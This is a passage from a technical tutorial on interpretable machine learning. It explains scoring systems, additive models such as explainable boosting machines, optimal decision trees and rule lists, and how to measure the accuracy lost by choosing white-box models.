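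with every point value limited to a whole number from -5 to 5. Unlike the lasso, this penalty counts the features and ignores the size of their coefficients, so it doesn't shrink the ones it keeps. But the search is much harder. There are 1.7 million ways to choose five features from 48 and 100,000 ways to give them points, which makes about 171 billion candidates. RiskSLIM calculates a lower limit on the loss for whole groups of candidates, and discards any group that can't beat the best model found so far.

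The search also produces an optimality gap, an upper bound on how much a better model could improve on the one found. If the gap is zero and the model predicts badly, the developer knows that the constraints are too strict for the data. For the five-feature model of the prisoner data, the gap was still 3.9% after 20 minutes, so a slightly better score may exist.

### Working through a recidivism score

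Rudin's paper shows the score that RiskSLIM built from the prisoner data. The score estimates a person's risk of being arrested within three years of release.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | -1 |

| Total score | Risk of arrest |
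|---|---|
| -1 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 26.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 95.3% |

A man released at 22 with three prior arrests, none for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests and one for his age. His score is 2 and his risk is 73.1%. With two more arrests, he would have 3 points and a risk of 88.1%. If he were 30 with his actual record, he would have 1 point and a risk of 50%.

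The risks follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^-(score - 1)),

which is logistic regression with an intercept of -1. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, or about 2.7. Since points are whole numbers, no condition in a scoring system of this kind can have a smaller effect than that.

The score is coarse because it is simple. Someone with two arrests gets the same points as someone with four, but a fifth arrest adds a point. For a person with three arrests who leaves prison the day before turning 40, the model predicts a 50% risk, compared with 26.9% if they leave a day later. The model has an AUC of about 0.70, so it ranks many pairs of people wrongly. Each predicted risk is an average for everyone with the same score.

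A scoring system is a good choice when people must calculate the score themselves or remember it. In *Optimized Scoring Systems*, Rudin and Ustun fitted the prisoner data in 20 minutes and say their method can handle millions of records. The number of features is more limiting than the number of records. Rudin and colleagues say current methods can handle tens of features within an hour, which is slow if experts want to change the constraints and try again.

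### Generalized additive models

The recidivism score treats prior arrests as a small staircase: no points for up to one arrest, one point for two to four, and two points for five or more. A generalized additive model (GAM) allows each feature a staircase with many more steps, or a smooth curve. Its equation is

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fp(xp).

E[y] is the expected value of the target, b is the intercept, and each f is a shape function, the curve that gives a feature's contribution at each of its values. The link function g puts the prediction on a scale where contributions can be added. For a numerical target, such as days in hospital, g can leave the prediction unchanged. For a yes-or-no target, g is usually the logarithm of the odds, because adding contributions directly to a probability could push it below 0% or above 100%.

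The traditional way to fit a GAM is backfitting. The algorithm fits a curve for one feature to what the other curves leave unexplained, does the same for the next feature, and keeps cycling through the features until the curves barely change.

The reader of a shape function finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads the height of the curve there. Developers usually shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A positive height then means the value raises the prediction above average. For example, if a diabetes model's curve for blood glucose has a height of -1.0 at a reading of 90 and 1.2 at 160, the difference is 2.2. A patient with a reading of 160 therefore has about nine times the odds of diabetes (e^2.2) of an otherwise identical patient with a reading of 90.

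A GAM takes longer to read than a linear model because each feature has a graph instead of a single number, and a model with 48 features can have 48 graphs. Developers can simplify the curves by penalising roughness, but this may hide real patterns. Rudin and colleagues mention a GAM in which the risk of death jumped at around retirement age. A heavily smoothed curve would have spread that jump over many years. They suggest combining a smooth curve for age with a separate step at retirement, though developers currently have to design these combinations by hand.

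GAMs suit data with many continuous features, such as age and laboratory results. Rudin and colleagues note that GAMs have been particularly successful with large sets of medical records. They are less suited to targets with several categories, or to features that matter only in complicated combinations.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its shape functions from thousands of small decision trees. Microsoft Research developed it, and it is available in InterpretML, an open-source Python package. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* says the EBM's designers aimed for accuracy comparable to that of random forests and boosted trees, which are black-box methods that combine many decision trees.

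For a numerical target, training works as follows:

1. The computer starts with a constant prediction and flat curves. It calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the actual outcomes and the current predictions.
2. It fits a small tree to the residuals using only the first feature. The tree might find that patients with a body mass index over 30 have an average residual of 40.
3. It multiplies the tree's output by a low learning rate and adds the result to that feature's curve. With a rate of 0.04, it adds 1.6 to the curve for values over 30.
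4. It recalculates the residuals and fits a tree to the next feature. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it repeats the cycle many times.
5. It adds up all the trees for each feature. The result is a table giving one contribution for each range of values, so nobody has to read the trees.
6. It repeats the whole process on different samples of the data and averages the curves. This is bagging, and it makes the curves less dependent on a few unusual records.

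The low learning rate keeps the order of the features from mattering much. Suppose a dataset accidentally contains the same feature twice, and its true effect is 40. With a learning rate of 1, the first copy would take all 40 and the second would get nothing. With a rate of 0.04, the first copy takes 1.6, the second takes 4% of the remaining 38.4, and so on, until the copies have about 20.4 and 19.6. The predictions are the same either way, but the low rate gives two similar curves instead of one large curve and one flat one.

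Since February 2024, the EBM software has by default included smoothing and greedy steps, which update the feature expected to bring the largest improvement, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the documentation for the version that handles numerical targets. Descriptions of the EBM usually still say that it updates features in strict rotation. The documentation warns that the changes may alter the learned graphs, so anyone who publishes an EBM's curves should record the software version and settings.

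A model's settings can change its curves a lot while barely affecting accuracy. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained EBMs to predict whether American adults had high incomes. They then searched for settings that also reduced the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while AUC only went from 0.929 to 0.928. The number of people classed as high earners fell slightly, from 1,692 to 1,630 out of 8,141. A flatter curve for sex doesn't prove that the model treats men and women alike, because related features can carry the same information.

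### Pairwise interactions and a worked prediction

Because single-feature curves can't show interactions, EBMs add a few pairwise terms of the form f(x1, x2). Ten features have 45 possible pairs and a hundred have 4,950, so the algorithm has to select among them. Caruana (2020), who helped develop the method, describes the procedure in tutorial slides. The algorithm first fits all the single-feature curves and freezes them. A quick method called FAST then ranks the pairs by how well they match the residuals. The user decides how many pairs to keep, and the algorithm fits them with the same kind of boosting.

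An EBM displays each pair as a heat map, with one feature along each axis and colour for the contribution. Suppose an EBM for diabetes makes this prediction for a patient:

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | -0.9 |
| Blood glucose | 160 | 1.2 |
| Body mass index | 34 | 0.5 |
| Age | 29 | -0.6 |
| Glucose and age together | 160 and 29 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 0.3 |

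The total of 0.3 is on the log-odds scale, and the logistic formula converts it into a risk of 57%. A doctor can see that glucose raised the risk the most and that the patient's youth lowered it. If glucose were 90, with a contribution of -1.0, and the pairwise term fell to 0, the total would be -2.0 and the risk 12%.

The pairwise term makes the result harder to explain. Glucose contributed 1.2 on its own, but the model doesn't determine how to divide the extra 0.1 between glucose and age. The heat maps are also much more detailed than the curves. InterpretML's default settings allow 64 ranges for each feature in a pair, so one map can contain 4,096 contributions. Three-way terms are possible, but Liyanage and Thayasivam note that the software leaves them out of its overview graphs.

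An EBM without pairs is therefore a sensible starting point. A developer can add pairs one at a time and keep only those that improve the predictions enough to justify another heat map.

### Constraints that make curves easier to trust

Experts often know the direction of an effect before seeing any data. A monotonicity constraint forces a contribution always to rise, or always to fall, as the feature increases. Rudin and colleagues show how to build one from steps. Write the shape function as

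f(x) = c1[x > t1] + c2[x > t2] + ...,

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If no c is negative, the curve can never fall. The recidivism score already has this form for prior arrests, with steps at two and five arrests and one point for each.

Constraints can make a model less accurate, and RiskSLIM can measure by how much. Ustun and Rudin worked with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for predicting seizures in intensive care, using 5,427 brain recordings. The first version used six features and had an AUC of 0.819. The doctors then asked for a score that was quicker to use, with at most four features and no more than two thresholds for any one brain-wave pattern. They also required that known risk factors, such as earlier seizures, never lower the predicted risk. The best score that met all the conditions had an AUC of 0.801, and the doctors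 could decide whether the easier score was worth the loss of 0.018. Rounding the coefficients of a single regression always produced a score that broke at least one condition.

A monotonic model isn't always readable. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* reports that boosted trees with monotonicity constraints are increasingly standard in credit modelling, but such a model may still combine hundreds of trees that nobody can follow. In an EBM with pairwise terms, a feature's rising curve doesn't guarantee that the prediction rises with that feature, because a pairwise term shown in a heat map can include the same feature and lower the prediction.

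Experts can also edit a model after training. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends training the most accurate EBM possible, then having an expert remove terms that make no sense or add missing ones, even if the edits make it less accurate. *BAM* (2026) argues that free-form curves can be hard to interpret, including those of neural additive models, which train a small neural network for each feature. BAM therefore restricts each pairwise function to a compact formula from the start. This leaves fewer irregular bumps to interpret, but the model may miss patterns that don't fit the formula.

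### Locally additive models

A recent alternative to heat maps is to give a feature several curves and state when each one applies. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces conditionally additive local models, or CALMs. Their equation is that of a GAM, except that the other features determine which curve a feature uses:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1, using curve r1) + ... + fp(xp, using curve rp).

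In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, it adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An ordinary GAM would average the patterns of commuters and leisure riders into a single curve. An EBM with pairwise interactions needed a curve and seven heat maps to show the effect of the hour.

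To train a CALM, the computer first fits a black-box model, such as boosted trees, and uses it to find features whose effects vary from case to case. It then looks for simple conditions, such as "working day", that separate the cases into groups with more consistent effects. It keeps only the conditions that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the black box. Finally, it fits the curves to the real outcomes, without the black box. A CALM can't include an interaction that the black box missed. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also uses black boxes, specifically large pretrained models, to choose interactions.

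In a CALM, changing one feature can also change which curve applies to another. In the rental model, the temperature curve switches between 6 and 7 am, so changing the hour from 6 to 7 causes a jump that the hour's own curve doesn't include. The jump adds between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the other features. The graph marks it with a dotted line and an arrow for its direction. When a change doesn't cross such a line, a reader can find its exact effect by subtracting one height from another. For example, moving from 8 to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on a working day and raises it by 134 on a day off.

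This exactness applies only to the model's predictions. In the EBM with pairs, the same change on working days mostly lowered the prediction by between 257 and 430, because the effect of the hour also depended on other conditions. This EBM predicted rentals more accurately than the CALM, so some of the variation that the CALM leaves out was probably real.

The researchers tested CALMs on 24 real datasets. CALMs never did clearly worse than an EBM without pairs. An EBM with pairs clearly beat them on 11 datasets and clearly lost on one, but it added 14 or 15 heat maps to an ordinary GAM, whereas CALMs added about eight curves. Allowing more conditions per curve improves accuracy but lengthens the model. On the numerical targets where boosted trees beat a GAM, CALMs with up to one condition per curve typically closed 17% of the gap. This rose to 37% with up to two conditions and 49% with up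 to three. Each added condition roughly doubled the number of interactions to read.

In a user study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affected predicted rentals. They got 54% right with the CALM's curves and 34% right with the EBM's curve and heat maps. The 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning got 65% and 31% right, respectively. The study didn't balance the order of the tests or the datasets, so practice or an easier dataset may explain part of the difference. Even so, the low scores suggest that heat maps are hard to read, and people still got nearly half the questions wrong with the simpler graphs.

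The choice between the two depends on how the features interact. In an artificial dataset where the effect of one feature switched according to the signs of two others, the CALM explained 99% of the variation and the EBM with pairs 71%. When two features interacted smoothly, the EBM did slightly better, explaining 97% to the CALM's 96%. A CALM is therefore worth trying when experts can name the conditions that change an effect, such as working days or a patient's sex. If the effect changes gradually as another feature changes, a heat map will usually fit it better, though the developer should first check that the intended readers can use one.

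## Building and reading decision trees and rule lists

An additive model captures an interaction only if it includes a term for that interaction. Decision trees and rule lists capture interactions by sorting cases into groups and making one prediction per group. A tree starts with a question at its root, and each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which gives the prediction. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Every rule list is equivalent to a lopsided tree, so developers build both with similar methods.

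### Growing a tree one question at a time

The classic way to grow a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART is greedy, meaning it picks the question that looks best at the moment and never revises it.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted. CART compares possible first questions by how mixed the resulting groups would be. A common measure is Gini impurity. For a group of n borrowers in which a share p defaulted, the impurity, weighted by the group's size, is

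n × (1 - p² - (1 - p)²).

This is zero when everyone in the group had the same outcome and highest when half of them defaulted. For all 100 borrowers together it is 100 × (1 - 0.16 - 0.36), or 48.

| First question | Borrowers answering yes | Borrowers answering no | Total impurity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 48.0 | 40 |
| More than three missed payments? | 30, with 24 defaults | 70, with 16 defaults | 34.3 | 22 |
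| Under 25? | 40, with 20 defaults | 60, with 20 defaults | 46.7 | 40 |

The errors are those the lender would make by predicting the more common outcome in each group. CART chooses the question about missed payments because that question lowers impurity the most.

The age question shows why CART doesn't just count errors. Half of the younger borrowers defaulted, compared with a third of the older ones, so age is somewhat informative and asking about it might make a better second question possible. But the number of errors stays at 40, so a method that counted errors would assign the question no value. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) tested this on 109 datasets. Greedy trees were more accurate when they used Gini impurity or a similar measure than when they counted errors. The opposite was true for methods that evaluate the whole tree at once.

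CART then repeats the procedure within each group of borrowers. It stops splitting a group when everyone in it had the same outcome or the tree reaches a size limit. By then, the last few questions may be based on only a few borrowers and fit chance patterns. The developer then prunes the tree by removing branches that improve accuracy too little to justify their extra leaves, and decides how much to prune by testing on held-out records.

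### Why greedy trees grow too large and change easily

Greedy growth fails when two questions are useful only together. For example, a nursery might have shade plants that die in the sun and sun plants that die in the shade, with equal numbers in every combination. Neither species nor position alone predicts survival, but together they determine it, so a tree with four leaves can classify every plant correctly. Because neither question yields any gain on its own, CART may first split on something irrelevant, such as pot colour, that happens to correlate slightly with survival in the training data. The tree then needs both useful questions on each side of that split, which takes eight leaves.

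*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are datasets on which a greedy tree does barely better than chance while another tree of the same depth is almost perfect. In earlier comparisons on real data, which the paper cites, optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets.

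Van der Linden and colleagues note that the optimal tree's one-to-two-point advantage applies only when both trees have the same depth limit. Without a limit, a greedy tree can match or beat the optimal tree's accuracy but needs more leaves. More training data didn't close the gap in size. They also describe an older experiment in which the longest path through a greedy tree was about twice as long as it should have been, although the average case passed through about the right number of questions. Someone checking a typical prediction might therefore not notice that the tree is too large to read as a whole. Rudin warns that a greedy method might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

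Greedy trees are also unstable. In the lending example, suppose a third possible question, "Any earlier default?", would put 32 borrowers with 25 defaults on one side and 68 with 15 defaults on the other. Its total impurity is 34.32, just above the 34.29 for missed payments. Then the lender corrects one defaulter's record from four missed payments to three. Moving him to the other group raises the impurity of the missed-payments question to 35.4, so CART splits on earlier defaults first instead. Every later question then depends on different groups, and the whole tree can change because of one corrected record. The predictions may change much less than the tree, which is a good reason not to treat the first question as the most important cause of default.

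### Putting a price on each rule

Optimal methods score the whole model. Rudin gives the objective they minimise:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

The size is the number of leaves in a tree or rules in a list, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each one. RiskSLIM uses the same kind of penalty when it builds scoring systems.

With 1,000 training cases and λ at 0.01, each rule adds 0.01 to the total, as much as 10 errors do. Suppose a list of three rules makes 330 errors, for a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. Adding a fourth rule that corrects 12 errors would lower the total to 0.358, while correcting only eight would raise it to 0.362. A new rule must correct more than 10 errors to improve the model, so a rule that covers fewer than 10 people is never worth adding.

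The right value of λ depends on the data and on how large a model the reader is willing to work through. Some researchers have suspected that optimal trees overfit more than greedy ones because they search harder for patterns. Van der Linden and colleagues trace this suspicion to comparisons that did not properly tune the size of the optimal trees, and they found that optimal trees overfitted less after tuning.

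### How CORELS proves that a rule list is optimal

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, which finds the rule list with the lowest possible value of this objective. They tested it on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, the source of the data in the COMPAS controversy. Software first combined 13 yes-or-no features into about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". There are about 25 billion ways to choose five of these conditions and put them in order. CORELS found the best list and proved it optimal in about 36 seconds on a laptop, after examining 28 million partial lists.

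CORELS doesn't have to evaluate every rule list because once a rule has decided a case, no later rule can change the prediction. The errors a partial list has already made, plus the penalty for its rules, are therefore a lower bound on the score of every list that begins the same way. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.36, and two opening rules already misclassify 350 of 1,000 people. Every list that starts with those rules scores at least 0.35 for the errors plus 0.02 for the rules, or 0.37, so CORELS discards all of these lists without evaluating them.

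Other bounds reduce the search further. If ten people have identical features and six of them reoffended, any list must get at least four wrong, so CORELS can count those errors in advance. When the researchers switched this bound off, the search on the Broward County data had not finished after two hours. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they leave the same people for later rules to decide, so CORELS keeps only the better one.

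The remaining calculations are quick because CORELS stores each condition as a string of bits, one per person, with a 1 for everyone who meets it. A processor can compare many bits in a single operation, so CORELS can quickly find the people who meet a new condition and whom no earlier rule covers. It also saves the results for each partial list, so when it adds a rule, it calculates only what that rule changes.

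The proof applies only to the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ. It doesn't guarantee that the list will predict well for new people, and a condition left out of the candidates might have produced a better list.

### Reading the Broward County list

Rudin prints one of the lists that CORELS built from these data. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

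1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 19-year-old man with no prior offences meets the first rule's condition, so the list predicts an arrest and the remaining rules don't apply. A 30-year-old woman with three prior offences is too old for the first two rules and has too few offences for the third, so the list predicts no arrest, but it would predict one if she had four.

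All three rules here predict an arrest, so their order makes no difference, but order matters in other lists. CORELS built one such list to predict whether New York police would find a weapon. It predicts a weapon if the officer saw a suspicious object. Otherwise, it predicts no weapon if the person was acting as a lookout, matched a description or made furtive movements, and a weapon for everyone else. A reader who looked only at the rule about lookouts would get the wrong prediction for a lookout with a suspicious object.

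Angelino and colleagues split the Broward County records into ten parts and tested lists on each part after building them from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when they counted its medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. That difference is much smaller than the variation between parts, so the two are about equally accurate. Neither is very accurate, since predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 54% of the time.

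Like COMPAS, the rule lists gave more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones. A likely reason is visible in the lists, which count prior offences. Black defendants in the data had 4.4 prior crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Knowing the reason doesn't make the difference fair, but it gives a court a specific issue to debate.

The lists were also fairly stable. With λ at 0.005, seven of the ten training sets produced the same three rules in some order, and the other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. With only age and prior offences as features, all ten produced the same two-rule list, with similar accuracy. Lists became less stable at lower values of λ, which allow more rules. This is a mild test of stability, since any two training sets share most of their records.

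### Optimal trees and the limits of scale

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to trees with an algorithm called GOSDT. It treats finding the best tree for each group of cases as a separate problem, whose answer depends only on which cases are in the group. Asking about sex and then age can produce the same group of young men as asking about age and then sex, so GOSDT solves that problem once and reuses the answer. For each group it keeps a lower and an upper limit on the best achievable score. If one question's lower limit is worse than another's upper limit, GOSDT drops the first question without working out its exact score.

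Like RiskSLIM, GOSDT reports an optimality gap if a developer stops it early, but CART does not. GOSDT can also minimise measures other than the error rate, which is useful when one outcome is rare. In the New York data, for instance, police found weapons in only about 3% of the searches, so a model that always predicted "no weapon" would be about 97% accurate but would miss every weapon.

CORELS and GOSDT both need yes-or-no features. To use age exactly, GOSDT turns it into a separate question for every gap between the ages in the data, so 50 different ages become 49 features. The computation grows quickly as features are added. By Babbar and colleagues' worst-case formula, finding the best tree of depth five requires solving on the order of 100 million problems when there are 20 yes-or-no features, and 900 trillion when there are 490. Lin and colleagues say GOSDT easily handles tens of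 thousands of cases but works best with a small or medium number of features.

Developers can reduce the number of questions by considering only some of the cut-off points. Lin and colleagues built an artificial dataset on which one common way of doing this lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. The loss may be smaller in practice. Van der Linden and colleagues cut each numerical feature at ten points, and other ways of cutting made no significant difference to their conclusions.

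A small penalty per rule (λ) also slows the search, because the algorithm has to consider longer models. On a smaller set of New York police records, CORELS took 0.6 seconds with λ at 0.04 and about 27 minutes with λ at 0.0025. The lists grew from two rules to between six and ten.

Newer methods give up some of the proof of optimality for speed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a black-box model's results to guess which parts of GOSDT's search matter. On the COMPAS data and a set of FICO loan records, this version generally reached the same accuracy faster than a commercial optimal-tree product.

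SPLIT, a method developed by Babbar and colleagues, searches thoroughly near the root and grows the rest of each candidate tree greedily. They found that greedy choices do the most harm near the root, where a bad question affects more cases, and little harm near the leaves. After choosing the top of the tree, SPLIT replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On bicycle rental data, GOSDT ran for about 1,000 seconds and SPLIT for about 10, with similar results. A faster variant usually took about one second.

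Even a tree found by exact search can be only slightly better than many others. For one set of home loan records, a related program from the same researchers returned 542 trees, of which 528 scored within 0.01 of the best possible value. A collection of nearly equal models like this is called a Rashomon set. A slightly different sample of borrowers could easily make another of these trees score best, so the developer might as well let a loan officer choose among them.

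### Turning a forest into weighted rules

Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) introduced SR4-Fit, which combines rules by addition. It first trains a random forest and turns the paths through its trees into rules. Each rule becomes a yes-or-no feature alongside the original ones. SR4-Fit then fits a linear model to all the features and drops those that contribute little.

To decide which rules to drop, SR4-Fit keeps two sets of weights. One set fits the data, and the other is a copy that SR4-Fit shrinks as the lasso does, setting small weights to zero. A penalty keeps the two sets close together, and SR4-Fit updates them in turn until they settle. It then removes every rule whose copied weight is zero.

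Murali Krishnan and Hougen tested SR4-Fit on American congressional elections and 14 standard datasets, partly because they consider ordinary decision trees unstable. On the six standard datasets with categories to predict, SR4-Fit averaged an F1 score of 0.816. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives that the model finds. RuleFit, the older method SR4-Fit builds on, scored 0.812, a single decision tree 0.775 and a random forest 0.832. SR4-Fit was thus substantially better than a tree but only slightly better than RuleFit. On the eight datasets with numerical targets, it explained 64% of the variation, compared with 60% for RuleFit and 55% for a tree.

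They also scored each model for understandability by averaging its stability, number of rules and conditions per rule. On the election categories, SR4-Fit scored 0.70 and the decision tree 0.25. The score was calculated without testing any readers, and it doesn't account for how a reader gets from the rules to a prediction. A tree sends each case to one leaf, but several of SR4-Fit's rules can apply to the same case, and the reader has to add up their weights. SR4-Fit is therefore closer to an additive model than to a rule list, and a user who needs an answer without a calculator may still prefer the tree.

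### Choosing between rules and sums

Rudin and colleagues recommend trees and rule lists for fairly clean tabular data that suits generalized additive models least, such as data with categories that interact in complicated ways or targets with more than two classes.

The same pattern can require a much larger model in one form than in another. If ten yes-or-no features each change a patient's risk independently, an additive model needs ten weights and an intercept. A tree must repeat its questions in every branch, and would need 1,024 leaves to represent all the combinations. Trees also turn gradual effects into steps. If risk rises steadily from age 20 to 60, a linear model describes the rise with one weight, while a tree with four leaves gives four levels of risk with sudden jumps between them. But if a drug is dangerous only for patients who are over 70, have kidney disease and take a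 certain other medicine, a single rule can express this exactly, while an additive model with pairwise terms can only approximate it.

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS rule lists with other researchers' scoring system for officers on the New York weapons data. The scoring system gave three points for a suspicious object and one each for a suspicious bulge and for sights or sounds of criminal activity. Officers would search people in over 30% of stops if the threshold were one point, and would find fewer than a quarter of the weapons if it were higher. With any of the CORELS lists, they would find at least 40% of the weapons while searching people in well under a quarter of stops. The lists could use other facts, such as where the stop took place, so the better results may not be due entirely to their form. But the scoring system also has few possible totals, which leaves few thresholds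 to choose from.

### How large a tree people can follow

No study gives a number of leaves beyond which people stop understanding a tree. Babbar and colleagues cite one study that found a strong link between fewer leaves and better comprehension, and another in which people rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable. In the second study, people also rated deep trees as more interpretable than shallow trees with the same number of leaves. This suggests that limiting depth alone is a poor way to keep a tree readable, although the ratings measure only how well people think they understand a tree.

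The right size for a tree also depends on the task. A full tree of depth three has eight leaves, which is about as many items as Rudin thinks people can handle at once. A full tree of depth five has 32, too many to keep in mind. Eight or so leaves is a sensible starting limit for a model that a judge or doctor must know as a whole. A larger tree can work if people only need to trace individual cases. The developer can check either choice by giving intended readers the tree and some new cases, then asking them what the tree will predict for each case and which single change would alter the result.

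## Measuring what a white-box model costs in accuracy

Published comparisons estimate how much accuracy is lost on average by using a white-box model, but the loss varies so much between datasets that anyone choosing a model should also measure it on their own data.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A developer can measure the cost in six steps:

1. Find out when staff record each feature, and remove any that they wouldn't know at the time of the prediction.
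2. Set aside test data that resemble the model's future use. If a hospital wants to predict next year's patients, the test patients should be more recent than the training patients. Every model gets the same split.
3. Choose a measure of accuracy and a margin, which is the largest loss that would be acceptable.
4. Fit a strong black box as a yardstick, such as boosted trees with well-tuned settings.
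5. Fit several white-box forms, such as logistic regression, an EBM and a sparse tree, and tune them as carefully as the black box. Pick the best one using part of the training data.
6. Compare that model with the yardstick once on the test data, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Evaluators have to choose the margin, the largest loss of accuracy they will accept, before they see the results, because almost any loss can look acceptable to someone who already prefers one of the models. It's easier to choose a margin in terms of decisions than AUC. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, 400 of whom will deteriorate, and enough nurses to follow up 1,000. If the black box's 1,000 highest-risk patients include 240 of the 400 and the white box's include 232, the white box misses eight more patients. The clinic might have decided beforehand to accept up to ten more misses in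 return for a score its doctors can check.

The confidence interval matters as much as the difference. With a margin of 0.005, a white-box model that trails by 0.003 passes if the interval for its loss runs from 0.001 to 0.004, even though it is almost certainly slightly worse. If the interval runs from -0.004 to 0.010, the developer can't tell whether the loss is within the margin and needs more test data. Papers often report such a result as "no significant difference", which is easy to mistake for evidence that the two models are equally good.

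Careless tuning can also decide the outcome of a comparison. IGANN, an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks, could outperform the EBM in its creators' tests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports the opposite result and attributes the difference to the settings in the earlier comparison, which allowed the EBM no interactions. A badly tuned white box makes the accuracy lost to interpretability look larger than it is, while a weak black box makes it look smaller.

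### Why many models can be nearly as good as the best

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for data with meaningful features. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally once developers have prepared such data well. She adds that developers can learn from reading a model how to improve the data for their next attempt. Benchmarks can't test this benefit, because every method gets the same fixed table. Other researchers have found some loss of accuracy on fixed tables. For example, the average AUC of Selbæk and Hammer's additive model was 0.017 lower than that of their black boxes.

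Rudin's reason for expecting a simple model to do well is the Rashomon set. This is the set of all models in a class that satisfy

error ≤ error of the best model + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. A limited amount of data can't single out one model, so many different models may fit about equally well. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a model that people can read. The 542 near-best decision trees for one set of home loan records illustrate how large such a set can be.

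This argument is about likelihood, and it depends on three conditions. The class must include both the black box and the simple models, or the set can't be used to measure how much accuracy is lost by giving up the black box. The simple models must also be spread widely through the class, because even a million near-best models would be no help if they all depended on the same intricate pattern. Finally, someone must be able to find the simple model, which can take a hard search.

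Noise makes the conditions easier to meet. Suppose a complex model captures the true pattern perfectly, while a simple one gets the pattern wrong for 10% of cases. If outcomes follow the pattern exactly, the complex model makes no errors and the simple model has a 10% error rate. Now suppose chance reverses 30% of the outcomes. The complex model's error rate rises to 30%. The simple model is wrong on 30% of the cases where it has the right pattern and 70% of those where it doesn't, so its overall error rate is 34%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4, and at 45% noise it would be 1. Noise also makes a complex pattern harder to learn from a limited number of cases, so in practice the complex model may lose even that advantage.

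Predictions of crime, illness and default are noisy in this sense, because much of what determines the outcome happens later or is never recorded. The argument is weaker for precise measurements with nearly predictable outcomes. It also depends on how accurate the best model is. If the best error is 10% and ε is one percentage point, a readable model with an error of 10.8% belongs to the set. If a new network then has an error of 9%, the readable model no longer belongs to the set.

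The Rashomon argument is therefore a good reason to look for an accurate white-box model, but the only way to show that one exists for a particular dataset is to fit the models.

### Comparing white-box models with one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compares interpretable models, mainly GAMs, and reports strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It places the EBM and IGANN on the frontier between the two, meaning that no other recent GAM tested beat either model on both counts. But the comparison used a narrow selection of datasets and left out many other kinds of readable model, so it supports the claim about GAMs much better than a claim about white-box models in general.

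*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a broader study from January 2026, compares nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical targets and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no targets. The researchers split each dataset four ways, tuned each method separately and kept the models fairly small.

For numerical targets, the EBM had the best average rank. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came second, followed by IGANN and a polynomial regression shortened with the lasso. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models did worse. A test on the scores instead of the ranks found no significant difference between the EBM and symbolic regression. These two and IGANN also did best when the researchers tested the models on a range of target values missing from the training data.

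The methods showed no such order for yes-or-no targets. The EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped. The researchers then tried to predict which of two methods would do better from a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and how separable its classes were. They succeeded for numerical targets but not for yes-or-no targets. A developer with a yes-or-no target will therefore probably have to try several forms of model.

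When one feature was strongly correlated with a numerical target, all the methods did about equally well. Checking for such a correlation is easy and can save a developer from building an EBM where a linear model would do.

The researchers also measured how much longer interpretable models take to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". GOSDT, the optimal tree method, took roughly 100 times as long as ordinary greedy tree-growing, but its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. IGANN was the slowest of the methods they timed. The extra time matters less than it sounds for a model that an institution will use for years, since each final model had to finish training within five minutes on a single processor core.

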